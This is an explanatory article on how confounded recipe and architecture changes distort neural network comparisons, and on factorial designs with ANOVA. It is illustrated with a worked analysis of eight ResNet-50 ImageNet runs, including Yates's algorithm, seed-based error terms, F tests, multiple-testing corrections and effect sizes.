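# Confounded comparisons of neural network architectures, and how factorial experiments with analysis of variance separate the effects of components

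## What a difference between two published models does and does not show

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled pictures with one part for training and another for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures, also 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 classes. ImageNet is much larger, and papers usually use the name to mean the subset from an annual competition. That subset has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 pictures for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual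 Recognition Challenge*).

The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test pictures for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct. The competition ranked entries by top-5 error, the percentage of pictures whose correct label is not among the network's five highest-scoring labels. The organisers withheld the labels of the test pictures, so papers often report accuracy on the validation pictures instead, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) does for most of its experiments.

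Any such score depends on an architecture, a training recipe and a random seed. The architecture is the network's layers, their sizes and how they connect. The training recipe is the set of choices the researchers make about training. It includes the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network's weights), the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), augmentation (random crops, flips and other alterations of the training pictures) and the number of epochs (passes through the training set). The seed starts the random number generator, which sets the initial weights and the order of the pictures. Two runs that differ only in seed end at slightly different accuracies.

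This seed noise can hide a small difference. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares three variants of a classifier, with three seeds each, on ImageNet-R, a benchmark of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.12 to 0.38 percentage points (pp), depending on the variant. One variant beat another by 0.1 pp on average, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82, so either may be better.

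More seeds cure that problem, but not differences in the recipe. The ImageNet competition gave every group the same training pictures and the same test, which is why *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, credits it with making architectures "directly, objectively comparable", but each group still chose its own recipe. Early CIFAR-10 baselines that Krizhevsky lists give an idea of how much the recipe matters. A convolutional network had an error rate of 18% without augmentation and 11% with it, and better tuning of weight decay and other settings cut the same architecture's error from 18% to 15% without augmentation. In *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of methods for designing networks automatically, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019) concluded that papers on CIFAR-10 differed in augmentation, training procedure and regularisation, and that improvements in these may have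 affected the reported results more than the new architectures did.

### Confounding

Two changes are confounded when an experimenter makes them together and so cannot separate their effects on accuracy. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, part of the statistics handbook from the US standards institute NIST, describes the experimenter as having "lost the ability to estimate some effects".

For example, in *Curating Same-Family Neural Networks for LLM-Guided Model Improvement*, Baghel, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) asked language models to propose better training recipes for a weak CIFAR-10 network, with or without the record of a stronger network from the same family in the prompt. The winning recipes from one run were as follows.

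| Stronger network in the prompt | Batch size | Dropout | Weight updates per epoch | Accuracy after one epoch | Accuracy after five epochs (mean of three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 512 | 0.2939 | 88 | 22.51% | 35.59% |
| Yes | 64 | 0.2000 | about 704 | 50.54% | 76.53% |

The two recipes used the same architecture, learning rate, momentum and image preparation, but differed in batch size and dropout. Batch size is the number of images the network processes before each update of its weights, and dropout is the fraction of units that training switches off at random to discourage memorisation. A batch of 64 gives eight times as many updates per epoch as a batch of 512, which could plausibly explain a lead of 28 percentage points. Most practitioners would probably credit batch size over a modest change in dropout, but they would be relying on what they already know about training,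 because the two accuracies fit a pure dropout effect just as well. Baghel and colleagues decline to credit batch size alone, since they did not change it by itself. They also did not compare the recipes at an equal number of updates, which would show whether a small batch helps for any reason other than the extra updates.

Two architectures can also differ in several components at once. *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?* (Jalili Torkamani, Hamid and Ishag, 2026) compares two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One had a single hidden layer of 120 units and 95,410 adjustable parameters. The other had three hidden layers, of 500, 300 and 60 units, and 561,470 parameters. With the settings that did best in validation, the small network classified 88.52% of the test pictures correctly and the large one 88.77%. Depth, width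 and parameter count all changed together, and the paper states that it cannot isolate the contribution of any of them. The gap is 25 pictures out of 10,000, from one training run per network, so it is weak evidence even that the large network as a whole is better.

### Main effects and interactions

Invented numbers show what the missing runs would add. Suppose that a paper presents a model with a new type of layer and a new recipe, which reaches 81% where the old model reached 76%. Someone then trains the two mixed versions as well:

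| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old layer | 76% | 78% |
| New layer | 77% | 81% |

In experimental design, layer and recipe are factors, "old" and "new" are their levels, and each combination of levels is a cell. A factor's main effect is the change in mean accuracy when that factor switches from old to new, averaged over the levels of the other factor. The new layer adds 1 pp under the old recipe and 3 pp under the new one, so its main effect is 2 pp. The new recipe adds 2 pp with the old layer and 4 pp with the new one, so its main effect is 3 pp. The interaction is how much one factor's effect depends on the level of the other. For two-level factors, it is half the difference between one factor's effects at the two levels of the other, here (3 − 1)/2 = 1 pp.

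The same 76% and 81% would also appear if the layer had contributed nothing. In that case, the old layer would reach 81% under the new recipe, and the new layer would stay at 76% under the old recipe.

Jalili Torkamani and colleagues trained a grid of this sort, with both networks under two learning rates and with or without a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, halving the learning rate raised the large network from 87.56% to 88.77% and lowered the small one from 88.22% to 87.68%, an interaction of about 0.9 pp. The large network did better in only one of the four matched settings. Averaged over all four, it trailed the small one by 0.16 pp, whereas in the selected pair it led by 0.25 pp. With one run per cell, seed noise could account for much of this, but a reader who saw only the selected pair would have no reason to suspect that the ranking might depend on the training settings.

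### Counting the unknowns

If two published models differ in *k* choices with two options each, the options combine into $2^k$ possible models. Fully describing the accuracies of these models takes $2^k$ numbers: the overall mean and $2^k - 1$ main effects and interactions. Comparing the two published models gives only one number, the difference between their accuracies.

With *k* = 2 factors, there are three effects to estimate, as in the invented grid. With *k* = 5, there are 31: five main effects, ten interactions between two factors, ten among three, five among four and one among all five.

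A little algebra shows what the single difference contains. Write *A* and *B* for the main effects and *AB* for the interaction, and let *a* and *b* be −1 for an old option and +1 for a new one. Then every cell obeys

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{mean} + \tfrac{1}{2}(A\,a + B\,b + AB\,ab).$$

The old model has *a* = *b* = −1 and the new one has *a* = *b* = +1. Subtracting the old model's result from the new one's leaves *A* + *B*, which in the invented grid is 2 + 3 = 5 pp. The interaction cancels because *ab* equals 1 in both models. The difference therefore gives the sum of the main effects, but not the individual main effects or the interaction. With five factors, the difference is a sum of sixteen unknowns (the five main effects, the ten three-factor interactions and the five-factor interaction), and the other fifteen interactions cancel.

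SAS's *Design Factors*, from the manual of a statistics package, gives this arrangement as an example of an unsuitable design, because no one can estimate the main effects of two factors independently if the factors have the same level in every run. Retraining both models with fifty seeds would give a more precise estimate of the factors' combined effect but would not show how much each one contributes.

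### Ablation and factorial design

Most papers respond to the problem with one-factor-at-a-time ablation. Researchers start from one model, replace or remove a single component, record the change, and restore the component before moving on to the next. For *k* components this takes only *k* + 1 runs, and it separates their effects, but only at one setting of everything else. In the invented grid, adding each change alone to the old model gives 1 pp for the layer and 2 pp for the recipe, which together fall short of the 5 pp to be explained. Removing each change alone from the new model gives 3 pp and 4 pp, which together exceed it. Both sets of measurements are correct, but they differ because the effect of each component depends on which version of the other is present. An ablation that only adds or only removes components cannot show how large that dependence is.

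A full factorial design trains every combination and yields all the main effects and interactions. With three factors there are eight runs, and each main effect compares the mean of four of them with the mean of the other four. Changing one factor at a time takes 16 runs for similar precision, four for the baseline and four for each of three altered versions, according to the Kirk-Othmer Encyclopedia of Chemical Technology (2024). A full design grows quickly, to 32 runs for five factors and 1,024 for ten, so experimenters with many factors often train a balanced selection of the combinations, called a fractional factorial design. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) then splits the variation in the results into a part for each factor, each interaction and seed noise.

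Interactions between architecture and recipe occur in practice. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) note in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that MobileNets and EfficientNets, two families of compact networks, work well almost exclusively with the RMSProp optimiser. A change of recipe reverses the ranking of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and DeiT-S, a transformer.

When training every combination of components is impractical, researchers can still remove some of the differences between two models. *Supervision, Not Architecture* (2026), a study of networks that find matching points in photographs, retrained the convolutional baseline on the same data and for a comparable number of iterations instead of quoting a published result. That rules out training data as an explanation for the gap, though the training objectives still differed.

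### Comparing whole systems

Comparing finished models is still a valid way to choose one. Someone who needs a classifier for a phone wants to know which available model works best and doesn't need to know why. They are right to test each model as a whole, since that is what they will install. But it is a mistake to treat the result as evidence about a single component.

Shahriar (2026), in *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, distinguishes choosing a model from comparing architectures. The study takes nine small networks with their publicly available weights, calls each combination a "model package", and trains all nine further under one recipe on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. MobileNetV4-Conv-S, from 2024, scored below MobileNetV3-Small, from 2019, by 0.16, 0.53 and 1.04 percentage points on the three datasets, respectively.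 This is useful to someone choosing between these two downloads, but it does not show that the newer architecture is worse, because the two sets of weights came from different training before the study began. Shahriar therefore also trained both networks from random weights, and the older one led again, by 2.55, 1.76 and 0.99 points. This makes the starting weights a less likely explanation, but the recipe may still suit one network better than the other, and each result comes from one random seed.

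*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the speed of two language models, Qwen3-8B running on version 0.11 of the serving software vLLM and Qwen3.5-9B running on version 0.23. It presents the result as evidence that the two complete systems behave differently, not as an estimate of the effect of architecture. A second test used the same software version for both models, but they still differed in training, scale, tokenizer and architecture, so the test could not separate the effects of these factors.

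### What to hold equal

Even a careful comparison has to match networks by size, which researchers may define by number of parameters, arithmetic operations per picture or measured speed. Dehghani and colleagues found that, among ImageNet classifiers, EfficientNets gave some of the best trade-offs between accuracy and both parameters and operations, while Swin transformers dominated on throughput, the number of pictures processed per second.

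The measurements by Shahriar allow the same exercise with limits in place of exact matches. On CIFAR-100 the most accurate network within each limit is:

| Limit | Most accurate network | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | EfficientNetV2-S | 86.98% |
| 5 million parameters | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.13% |
| 0.10 billion multiply-accumulate operations | MobileNetV3-Small | 82.43% |
| 5 ms per picture on an NVIDIA L4 GPU | ResNet18 | 82.53% |
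| 25 ms per picture on one CPU thread | MobileNetV3-Small | 82.43% |

ResNet18 performs about 30 times as many operations as MobileNetV3-Small. It takes nine times as long on the CPU but less than half as long on the GPU, because its large, regular operations suit the GPU. A change to a single design can also increase both the number of operations and the speed. In *MicroViTv2* (2026), replacing the first layer of a small transformer with a 3×3 convolution added 2.6% to the operations and raised throughput by 5.1%.

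Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches and process them as a sequence. Their parameter counts can be very misleading, because two networks with similar counts can require very different amounts of computation. When Dehghani and colleagues enlarged one network's patches from 8 to 64 pixels a side, the number of parameters rose slightly, from 86.5 to 95.3 million, while the number of operations fell from 78.54 to 0.93 billion.

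Matching models on the number of operations can also make a comparison unfair, because researchers may have to shrink the baseline so much that it is no longer competitive. Dehghani and colleagues cite a comparison in which the language model BERT was cut down to 20 million parameters and 6 layers to match the operations of a new design called Perceiver IO, which had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. They recommend plotting accuracy against every available measure of the resources a model uses, and reporting several matched comparisons when no single one is fair.

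## Factorial ANOVA step by step, on eight training runs of ResNet-50

Factorial design comes from agricultural research. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher worked at Rothamsted, a research station in England where experimenters tested fertilisers and crop varieties on small plots. A common maxim was that a field trial should address one question at a time. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) called this view "wholly mistaken". He argued that one large experiment on several factors is more efficient than a series of simple ones, and that the answer to one question often depends on another that the experimenter has left out.

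His colleague Frank Yates described the danger in *Complex Experiments* (1935). He imagined a fertiliser expert who does every test on one variety of a crop, and a plant breeder who compares varieties under one standard dressing of fertiliser. If the breeder finds a better variety, the fertiliser results apply to a plant that farmers will stop growing. The breeder's ranking, in turn, applies to a dressing that the fertiliser expert may advise against. Comparing architectures under one training recipe, or recipes on one architecture, can go wrong in the same way.

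Yates also described a real trial on peas. Six plots with neither nitrogen nor potash yielded 317.3 pounds in total, six with only nitrogen 365.1, six with only potash 307.5, and six with both 327.1. Nitrogen therefore added 47.8 pounds without potash but only 19.6 with it. An experimenter who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have thought it almost useless. However, the difference between the two increases was small enough to be due to chance.

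Two years later, Yates published *The design and analysis of factorial experiments* (1937), a manual for experimenters who already wanted to use such designs but had trouble laying them out and analysing them. His method of calculation works just as well for experiments on neural networks.

### The eight runs

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and many later papers use it as a baseline. Its published ImageNet accuracy ranged from 75.2% to 79.5% across papers. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the architecture unchanged and looked for the best way to train it. Their 300-epoch recipe, A2, reached 79.85%.

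To find out which ingredients mattered, they varied the loss, the learning rate, the weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) and the use of repeated augmentation. The resulting table has 22 runs. Eight of them, all at a weight decay of 0.02, form a complete grid of three factors with two levels each:

| Loss | Learning rate | Without repeated augmentation | With repeated augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
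| Cross-entropy | 0.003 | 77.71% | 78.22% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.005 | 79.00% | 79.18% |
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.003 | 78.74% | 79.16% |
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.005 | 79.57% | 79.85% |

The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The choice of loss matters here because the recipe mixes training pictures, either by blending two of them or by pasting part of one into another. Cross-entropy treats the labels of a mixed picture as shares that sum to one. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and Wightman and colleagues set the target to yes for every class in the mixture. Repeated augmentation puts several differently altered copies of the same picture into a batch.

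Wightman and colleagues discussed these runs one comparison at a time and did not do an analysis of variance, so the ANOVA below is a new calculation from their published accuracies. All three factors belong to the training recipe, but the arithmetic would be the same if one of them were an architecture.

### From accuracies to effects

Let $x_L$, $x_R$ and $x_A$ stand for the loss, the learning rate and repeated augmentation. Each is −1 at the level found in the weakest run (cross-entropy, 0.003, no repeated augmentation) and +1 at the other level. The linear model for the accuracy *y* of a run is

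$$y = m + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_L x_L + E_R x_R + E_A x_A + E_{LR}x_Lx_R + E_{LA}x_Lx_A + E_{RA}x_Rx_A + E_{LRA}x_Lx_Rx_A\right) + e.$$

Here *m* is the mean accuracy, each *E* is an effect in percentage points, and *e* is seed noise. There are three main effects, three interactions between pairs of factors and one interaction among all three.

The four runs with binary cross-entropy average 79.33% and the four with cross-entropy 78.53%, so the main effect of the loss is +0.80 pp. The higher learning rate adds an average of 0.76 pp under binary cross-entropy and 1.125 pp under cross-entropy. The interaction between loss and learning rate is half the difference, −0.18 pp. Computed separately, this interaction is −0.135 pp with repeated augmentation and −0.23 pp without it. The three-way interaction is half the difference between those two values, +0.05 pp.

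The halving is a convention that the Rothamsted station report (1935) introduced so that main effects and interactions would all have the same standard error.

One formula covers all seven effects. For each effect, multiply every accuracy by +1 or −1 and add up the results to get a contrast *C*. The sign for a run is the product of the *x* values that appear in that effect's term of the model. With *k* factors and *n* runs per cell,

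$$C = \sum_i c_i y_i, \qquad E = \frac{C}{n\,2^{k-1}}.$$

In this grid *k* = 3 and *n* = 1, so each effect is its contrast divided by 4. *Chapter 6. Supplemental Text Material*, a supplement to a textbook on experimental design, shows that least-squares regression gives the same estimates.

Yates found a way to compute all the contrasts by adding and subtracting neighbouring numbers. The runs are listed so that the loss changes on every row, the learning rate on every second row and repeated augmentation on every fourth. The top half of the next column contains the sums of adjacent pairs, and the bottom half contains their differences, lower minus upper. Two more columns follow, each computed in the same way from the one before it.

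| Run (loss, learning rate, repeated augmentation) | Accuracy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Contrast for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE, 0.003, no | 77.71 | 156.45 | 315.02 | 631.43 | (sum of all runs) |
| BCE, 0.003, no | 78.74 | 158.57 | 316.41 | 3.21 | Loss |
| CE, 0.005, no | 79.00 | 157.38 | 1.60 | 3.77 | Learning rate |
| BCE, 0.005, no | 79.57 | 159.03 | 1.61 | −0.73 | Loss × learning rate |
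| CE, 0.003, yes | 78.22 | 1.03 | 2.12 | 1.39 | Augmentation |
| BCE, 0.003, yes | 79.16 | 0.57 | 1.65 | 0.01 | Loss × augmentation |
| CE, 0.005, yes | 79.18 | 0.94 | −0.46 | −0.47 | Learning rate × augmentation |
| BCE, 0.005, yes | 79.85 | 0.67 | −0.27 | 0.19 | All three |

(CE is cross-entropy and BCE is binary cross-entropy.)

### Splitting the variation

ANOVA starts from the total sum of squares, which measures how far the runs lie from their common mean. To calculate it, subtract the mean accuracy, 78.93%, from each of the eight accuracies, square the differences and add them up. The total is 3.405. Each effect accounts for a part of it:

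$$SS = \frac{C^2}{n\,2^k}.$$

| Effect | Estimate (pp) | Sum of squares | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | +0.94 | 1.777 | 52.2% |
| Loss | +0.80 | 1.288 | 37.8% |
| Augmentation | +0.35 | 0.242 | 7.1% |
| Loss × learning rate | −0.18 | 0.067 | 2.0% |
| Learning rate × augmentation | −0.12 | 0.028 | 0.8% |
| All three | +0.05 | 0.005 | 0.1% |
| Loss × augmentation | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.0% |

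The seven parts add up to the total because the contrasts are orthogonal, meaning that if the signs of any two are multiplied run by run, the products sum to zero. This requires the same number of runs in every cell. When some cells are missing or have extra runs, the parts overlap, and the analysis needs other methods.

The main effects account for 97% of the variation, so a model without interactions fits these runs fairly well. It predicts 79.98% for the best cell, which reached 79.85%, and 77.88% for the worst, which reached 77.71%.

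Each part also has degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons that go into it. A factor with *a* levels has *a* − 1, and an interaction has the product of its factors' degrees of freedom, so every effect in a grid of two-level factors has one. Eight runs give eight degrees of freedom. The mean uses one and the effects use seven, which leaves none for measuring noise.

### Adding components and removing them

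*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists both removing components from the finished method and adding them to a baseline as forms of ablation. The eight runs show what results each form would have given for this recipe.

| Component | Gain when added alone to the weakest run | Loss when removed alone from the strongest run | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 1.03 pp | 0.67 pp | 0.80 pp |
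| Higher learning rate | 1.29 pp | 0.69 pp | 0.94 pp |
| Repeated augmentation | 0.51 pp | 0.28 pp | 0.35 pp |
| Sum | 2.83 pp | 1.64 pp | 2.09 pp |

The strongest run beats the weakest by 2.14 percentage points. The gains from adding each component alone sum to about a third more than this, and the losses from removing each one alone sum to about a quarter less. From the same eight runs, a paper that only added components could report an effect of the learning rate nearly twice as large as one that only removed them would report.

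The model explains the discrepancy. When the loss changes alone in the weakest run, the other two factors sit at −1, and the gain is

$$E_L - E_{LR} - E_{LA} + E_{LRA} = 0.80 + 0.18 - 0.00 + 0.05 = 1.03.$$

When it changes in the strongest run, the other two factors sit at +1, and the pairwise interactions enter with the opposite sign:

$$E_L + E_{LR} + E_{LA} + E_{LRA} = 0.80 - 0.18 + 0.00 + 0.05 = 0.67.$$

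When the results for all three components are added up, each pairwise interaction appears twice, once for each of its factors, with a minus sign in the total for adding components and a plus sign in the total for removing them. The three pairwise interactions sum to −0.30 pp, so they raise the first total by about 0.60 pp and lower the second by as much. This means each component helps less when the others are already present. The pairwise interactions cancel out of the joint gain of 2.14 pp, which is the sum of the main effects plus the three-way interaction.

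Researchers can also add components one at a time, keeping each one. The contributions then always sum to 2.14 pp, but the size of each depends on the order in which the components are added. Binary cross-entropy adds 1.03 pp if it comes first and 0.67 pp if it comes last.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) rejects both forms of one-at-a-time ablation for this reason. If two components help only in combination, adding either one alone shows no improvement. Its experiment switches four aids for a coding agent on or off and tests a balanced half of the 16 combinations, plus a few extra cells. With only three components, doing both ablations covers all eight combinations. Four runs test the weakest model and each single addition to it, and four more test the strongest model and each single removal from it. These runs already form a factorial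 experiment and can be analysed as one. With five components, the two ablations cover only 12 of the 32 combinations.

One-at-a-time comparisons also all reuse the same baseline run, so if that run did badly by chance, every component looks better than it is. Because the comparisons share a baseline, their sums of squares and that of the interaction need not add up to the treatments' total. In the pea trial, Yates calculated sums of squares for nitrogen alone against no fertiliser, for potash alone against no fertiliser, and for the interaction. Together these came to 231.54, but the treatments' total sum of squares was 317.62.

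### An error term from a hundred seeds

The calculation so far has ignored seed noise. To judge whether an effect is larger than that noise, ANOVA needs an estimate of it, called the error term, which normally comes from running each cell more than once. With *n* runs per cell, an eight-cell grid has 8(*n* − 1) degrees of freedom for error. With *n* = 1 it has none, because the ANOVA model has eight unknowns and fits the eight accuracies exactly, including their noise.

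One way around this is to assume that the highest-order interaction is zero and treat its measured value as noise. Yates recommended this for large designs, which have many such interactions, but this grid has only one. An error estimate with one degree of freedom is so unreliable that an effect needs a sum of squares 161 times that of the error to pass the usual 5% test. The learning rate and the loss would pass, at 394 and 285 times, but repeated augmentation, at about 54 times, would not.

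Wightman and colleagues also trained the A2 recipe, the best cell of the grid, with 100 other seeds. The accuracies ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a mean of 79.72% and a standard deviation of 0.10 pp. That standard deviation can provide the error term, with 99 degrees of freedom.

Fisher might not have approved of using an error estimate from outside the experiment. In his later lecture *A Fresh Look at the Basic Principles of the Design and Analysis*, Yates recalled how often Fisher insisted that each experiment should determine its own error. Yates thought this suited field trials but not every kind of work. If a laboratory makes a long series of similar measurements with only two readings of each, he considered its past record a better guide to error than the two readings. ImageNet training is more like laboratory work than a field trial, since a run takes days of computing and the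 same recipe on the same data behaves much the same each time.

The rest is short. An effect is the difference between two means of four runs. If one run has variance $\sigma^2$, each mean has variance $\sigma^2/4$, so the difference has variance $\sigma^2/2$. The standard error of every effect is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{0.10}{1.414} = 0.07\ \text{pp}.$$

The 95% intervals are 0.66 to 0.94 pp for the loss, 0.80 to 1.08 pp for the learning rate and 0.21 to 0.49 pp for repeated augmentation, or 0.14 pp on either side of each estimate. Comparing two single runs, as in an ablation, gives a standard error of 0.14 pp, twice that of the factorial estimates.

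The learning rate's share is larger than the loss's (52% against 38%), but that order could easily be due to chance. The two effects differ by 0.14 pp, and the standard error of that difference is 0.10 pp.

### The F test

The F test compares an effect's mean square, which is its sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, with the mean square for error:

$$F = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}/df_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{error}}/df_{\text{error}}}.$$

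If the true effect is zero, both mean squares estimate the same noise variance, and *F* is usually near 1. A real effect increases only the numerator. The mean square for error here is 0.10² = 0.01. With 1 and 99 degrees of freedom, *F* exceeds 3.94 by chance alone in 5% of cases. For an effect with one degree of freedom, *F* also equals the squared ratio of the estimate to its standard error. The test assumes that the errors are independent, follow a normal distribution and have the same spread in every cell.

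| Effect | F | p-value | Threshold after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 178 | below 0.0001 | 0.0071 |
| Loss | 129 | below 0.0001 | 0.0083 |
| Augmentation | 24 | below 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| Loss × learning rate | 6.7 | 0.011 | 0.0125 |
| Learning rate × augmentation | 2.8 | 0.10 | 0.0167 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.50 | not reached |
| Loss × augmentation | 0.0 | 0.97 | not reached |

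A p-value is the probability of an *F* at least this large if the true effect is zero.

A factor that explains more of the variation does not always have a smaller p-value. In *Quantitative Performance Evaluation for Embedded Systems*, a course at TU Delft, Chen calls the share of variation "importance" and the comparison with error "significance". In one of Chen's examples, three versions of an algorithm are each timed five times. The choice of version explains 10% of the variation in running time, but *F* is only 0.7 because runs of the same version differ so much. In the ResNet-50 grid, repeated augmentation explains just 7% of the variation but has an *F* of 24.

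### Correcting for seven tests

The table needs its last column because one ANOVA includes seven tests. If all seven true effects were zero and the tests independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%. In *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA*, Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2015) checked the 2010 volumes of six psychology journals. Almost half of the articles used an ANOVA with several factors, and about 1% of those articles corrected for the number of tests.

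The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0071 for each of the seven. Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the probability of any false positive at 5% or below. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/7, 0.05/6, 0.05/5 and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that effect and all later ones count as not significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected proportion of false positives among the effects declared significant. Its threshold for the fourth-smallest of seven p-values is 0.029.

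The three main effects are significant under every method. The interaction between loss and learning rate (p = 0.011) is not significant under Bonferroni's method, just significant under Holm's, and comfortably significant under Benjamini and Hochberg's. The result under Holm's method depends on rounding. A standard deviation of 0.102 pp would also be printed as 0.10, but would raise the p-value to 0.013, above the threshold of 0.0125.

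A single test of all seven effects together gives an *F* of about 49, but the main effects alone are enough to produce that value, so the test doesn't show whether the components interact. Cramer and colleagues warn against relying on such a test for this reason. Pooling only the four interactions gives an *F* of 2.5, almost exactly at the 5% threshold. The evidence is similar for the gap between adding and removing components, which is 2.83 − 1.64 = 1.19 pp with a standard error of 0.49 pp. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

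A researcher who had predicted the loss-by-learning-rate interaction in advance, and tested nothing else, could use the uncorrected threshold of 0.05, but nobody made that prediction here. The effects of the two changes probably overlap a little, and a few more seeds per cell should show whether they do.

Interactions are hard to detect in general. When Yates presented *Complex Experiments* in 1935, Jerzy Neyman objected that factorial experiments estimate interactions with low precision. Yates replied that he had since added a factor of one half to his definition of an interaction. VSNi's *The rule of three*, a history of Rothamsted's statisticians, points out that this didn't answer the objection, because halving an interaction also halves its standard error and leaves their ratio unchanged. In the ResNet-50 grid, an interaction has to reach 0.14 pp to pass even an uncorrected test, so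 one factor's effect has to change by 0.28 pp between the levels of another.

### Weak points of the eight runs

The error term comes from the best cell alone, but the standard error needs the average variance over all eight. Differences in noise between cells are not a problem in themselves, because every effect weights all eight runs equally, but the standard error would be too small if the best cell were unusually stable. Results from Wightman and colleagues give some reason for concern. They trained their three recipes, for 600, 300 and 100 epochs, with ten seeds each and found standard deviations of 0.14, 0.09 and 0.09 pp. If 0.14 pp were typical of the grid, the p-value for the loss-by-learning-rate interaction would rise to about 0.07, though the main effects would still be clear.

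All eight runs also used seed 0 and so started from the same weights. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends using the same seeds for an ablation as for the main result. This makes sense with several seeds, but with only one, a component's effect is hard to separate from luck. Seed 0 gave the best cell 79.85%, which is 0.13 pp above the mean of the other 100 seeds. If seed 0 raised accuracy equally in every cell, the increase cancels out of all the effects. If it raised accuracy only in the best cell, it increases every estimate by 0.13/4 = 0.03 pp, since that cell has a plus sign in every contrast.

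The second possibility is plausible because of how the recipe was selected. A2 has the highest accuracy of the 22 runs in the table, and the researchers had already narrowed down the learning rates and weight decays in earlier experiments. A recipe that wins such a search tends to be a good one that also had a lucky run. On ImageNet-V2, a separate test set of 10,000 pictures, seed 0 was slightly below average, at 67.90% against a mean of 67.99%.

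Replacing 79.85% with the 100-seed mean of 79.72% barely changes the effects of the loss (from 0.80 to 0.77 pp) and the learning rate (from 0.94 to 0.91 pp). But their interaction grows from −0.18 to about −0.22 pp, and its p-value drops to about 0.002, low enough to remain significant after Bonferroni correction. The replacement is fair only if the other seven runs didn't also have lucky seeds, and nobody has measured that.

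The "loss" factor combines two changes. The formula went from cross-entropy to binary cross-entropy, and the targets went from shares that sum to one to a value of 1 for every class in the mixture. In one check at the best settings, Wightman and colleagues used binary cross-entropy with the old targets and reached 79.57%, between the 79.18% of cross-entropy and the 79.85% of the full change. They decline to conclude that binary cross-entropy is better by itself. The 0.80 pp effect therefore reflects both changes together, and separating them would require a fourth factor.

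A main effect is also an average over the settings tested, so it may differ for other settings. The same table contains a second complete grid, which allows a partial check. In this grid the learning rate stays at 0.005 and the weight decay is 0.02 or 0.03. Four of the runs belong to both grids. The loss adds 0.68 pp in the second grid and repeated augmentation 0.31 pp, close to the first results. The interactions are less stable. Repeated augmentation adds 0.61 pp with cross-entropy at the higher weight decay, but only 0.15 to 0.28 pp in the other three combinations of loss and weight decay. Wightman and colleagues write that the interactions of repeated augmentation with other settings are complex and not well understood, and they leave it out of their 100-epoch recipe.

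### What a share of variance measures

The shares in the ANOVA table are values of eta squared, the most common measure of effect size for ANOVA:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}.$$

*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a practical guide, recommends it for comparing effects within a study but not between studies, because the total grows whenever an experimenter varies something else. Partial eta squared leaves the other factors out of the denominator:

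$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}.$$

Eta squared and partial eta squared can differ greatly. If each of the eight cells had five runs, with the same means as now and a standard deviation of 0.10 pp within each cell, repeated augmentation would have an eta squared of 7% and a partial eta squared of 79%. The interaction between loss and learning rate would have 2% and 51%. Partial values do not add up to 100%, and readers who treat them as shares of the total will badly overrate small effects. In the actual grid, with one run per cell, the error sum of squares is zero, so partial eta squared would be 100% for any effect.

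Eta squared is also slightly too high on average, since noise adds something to every sum of squares. Omega squared subtracts the expected amount:

$$\omega^2 = \frac{df_{\text{effect}}\,(MS_{\text{effect}} - MS_{\text{error}})}{SS_{\text{total}} + MS_{\text{error}}},$$

where *MS* is a mean square. With the borrowed error term, it gives 51.7% for the learning rate, 37.4% for the loss, 6.8% for repeated augmentation and 1.7% for the loss-by-learning-rate interaction. The correction is small because seed noise is small compared with the main effects.

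None of these corrections removes the dependence on the levels that the experimenter chose. The ResNet-50 table includes runs at a learning rate of 0.002, with repeated augmentation and the same weight decay, so it is possible to swap one level and see what happens:

| Learning rates compared | Effect of the loss | Loss's share of variation | Learning rate's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 and 0.005 | 0.81 pp | 48% | 51% |
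| 0.002 and 0.005 | 0.77 pp | 17% | 83% |

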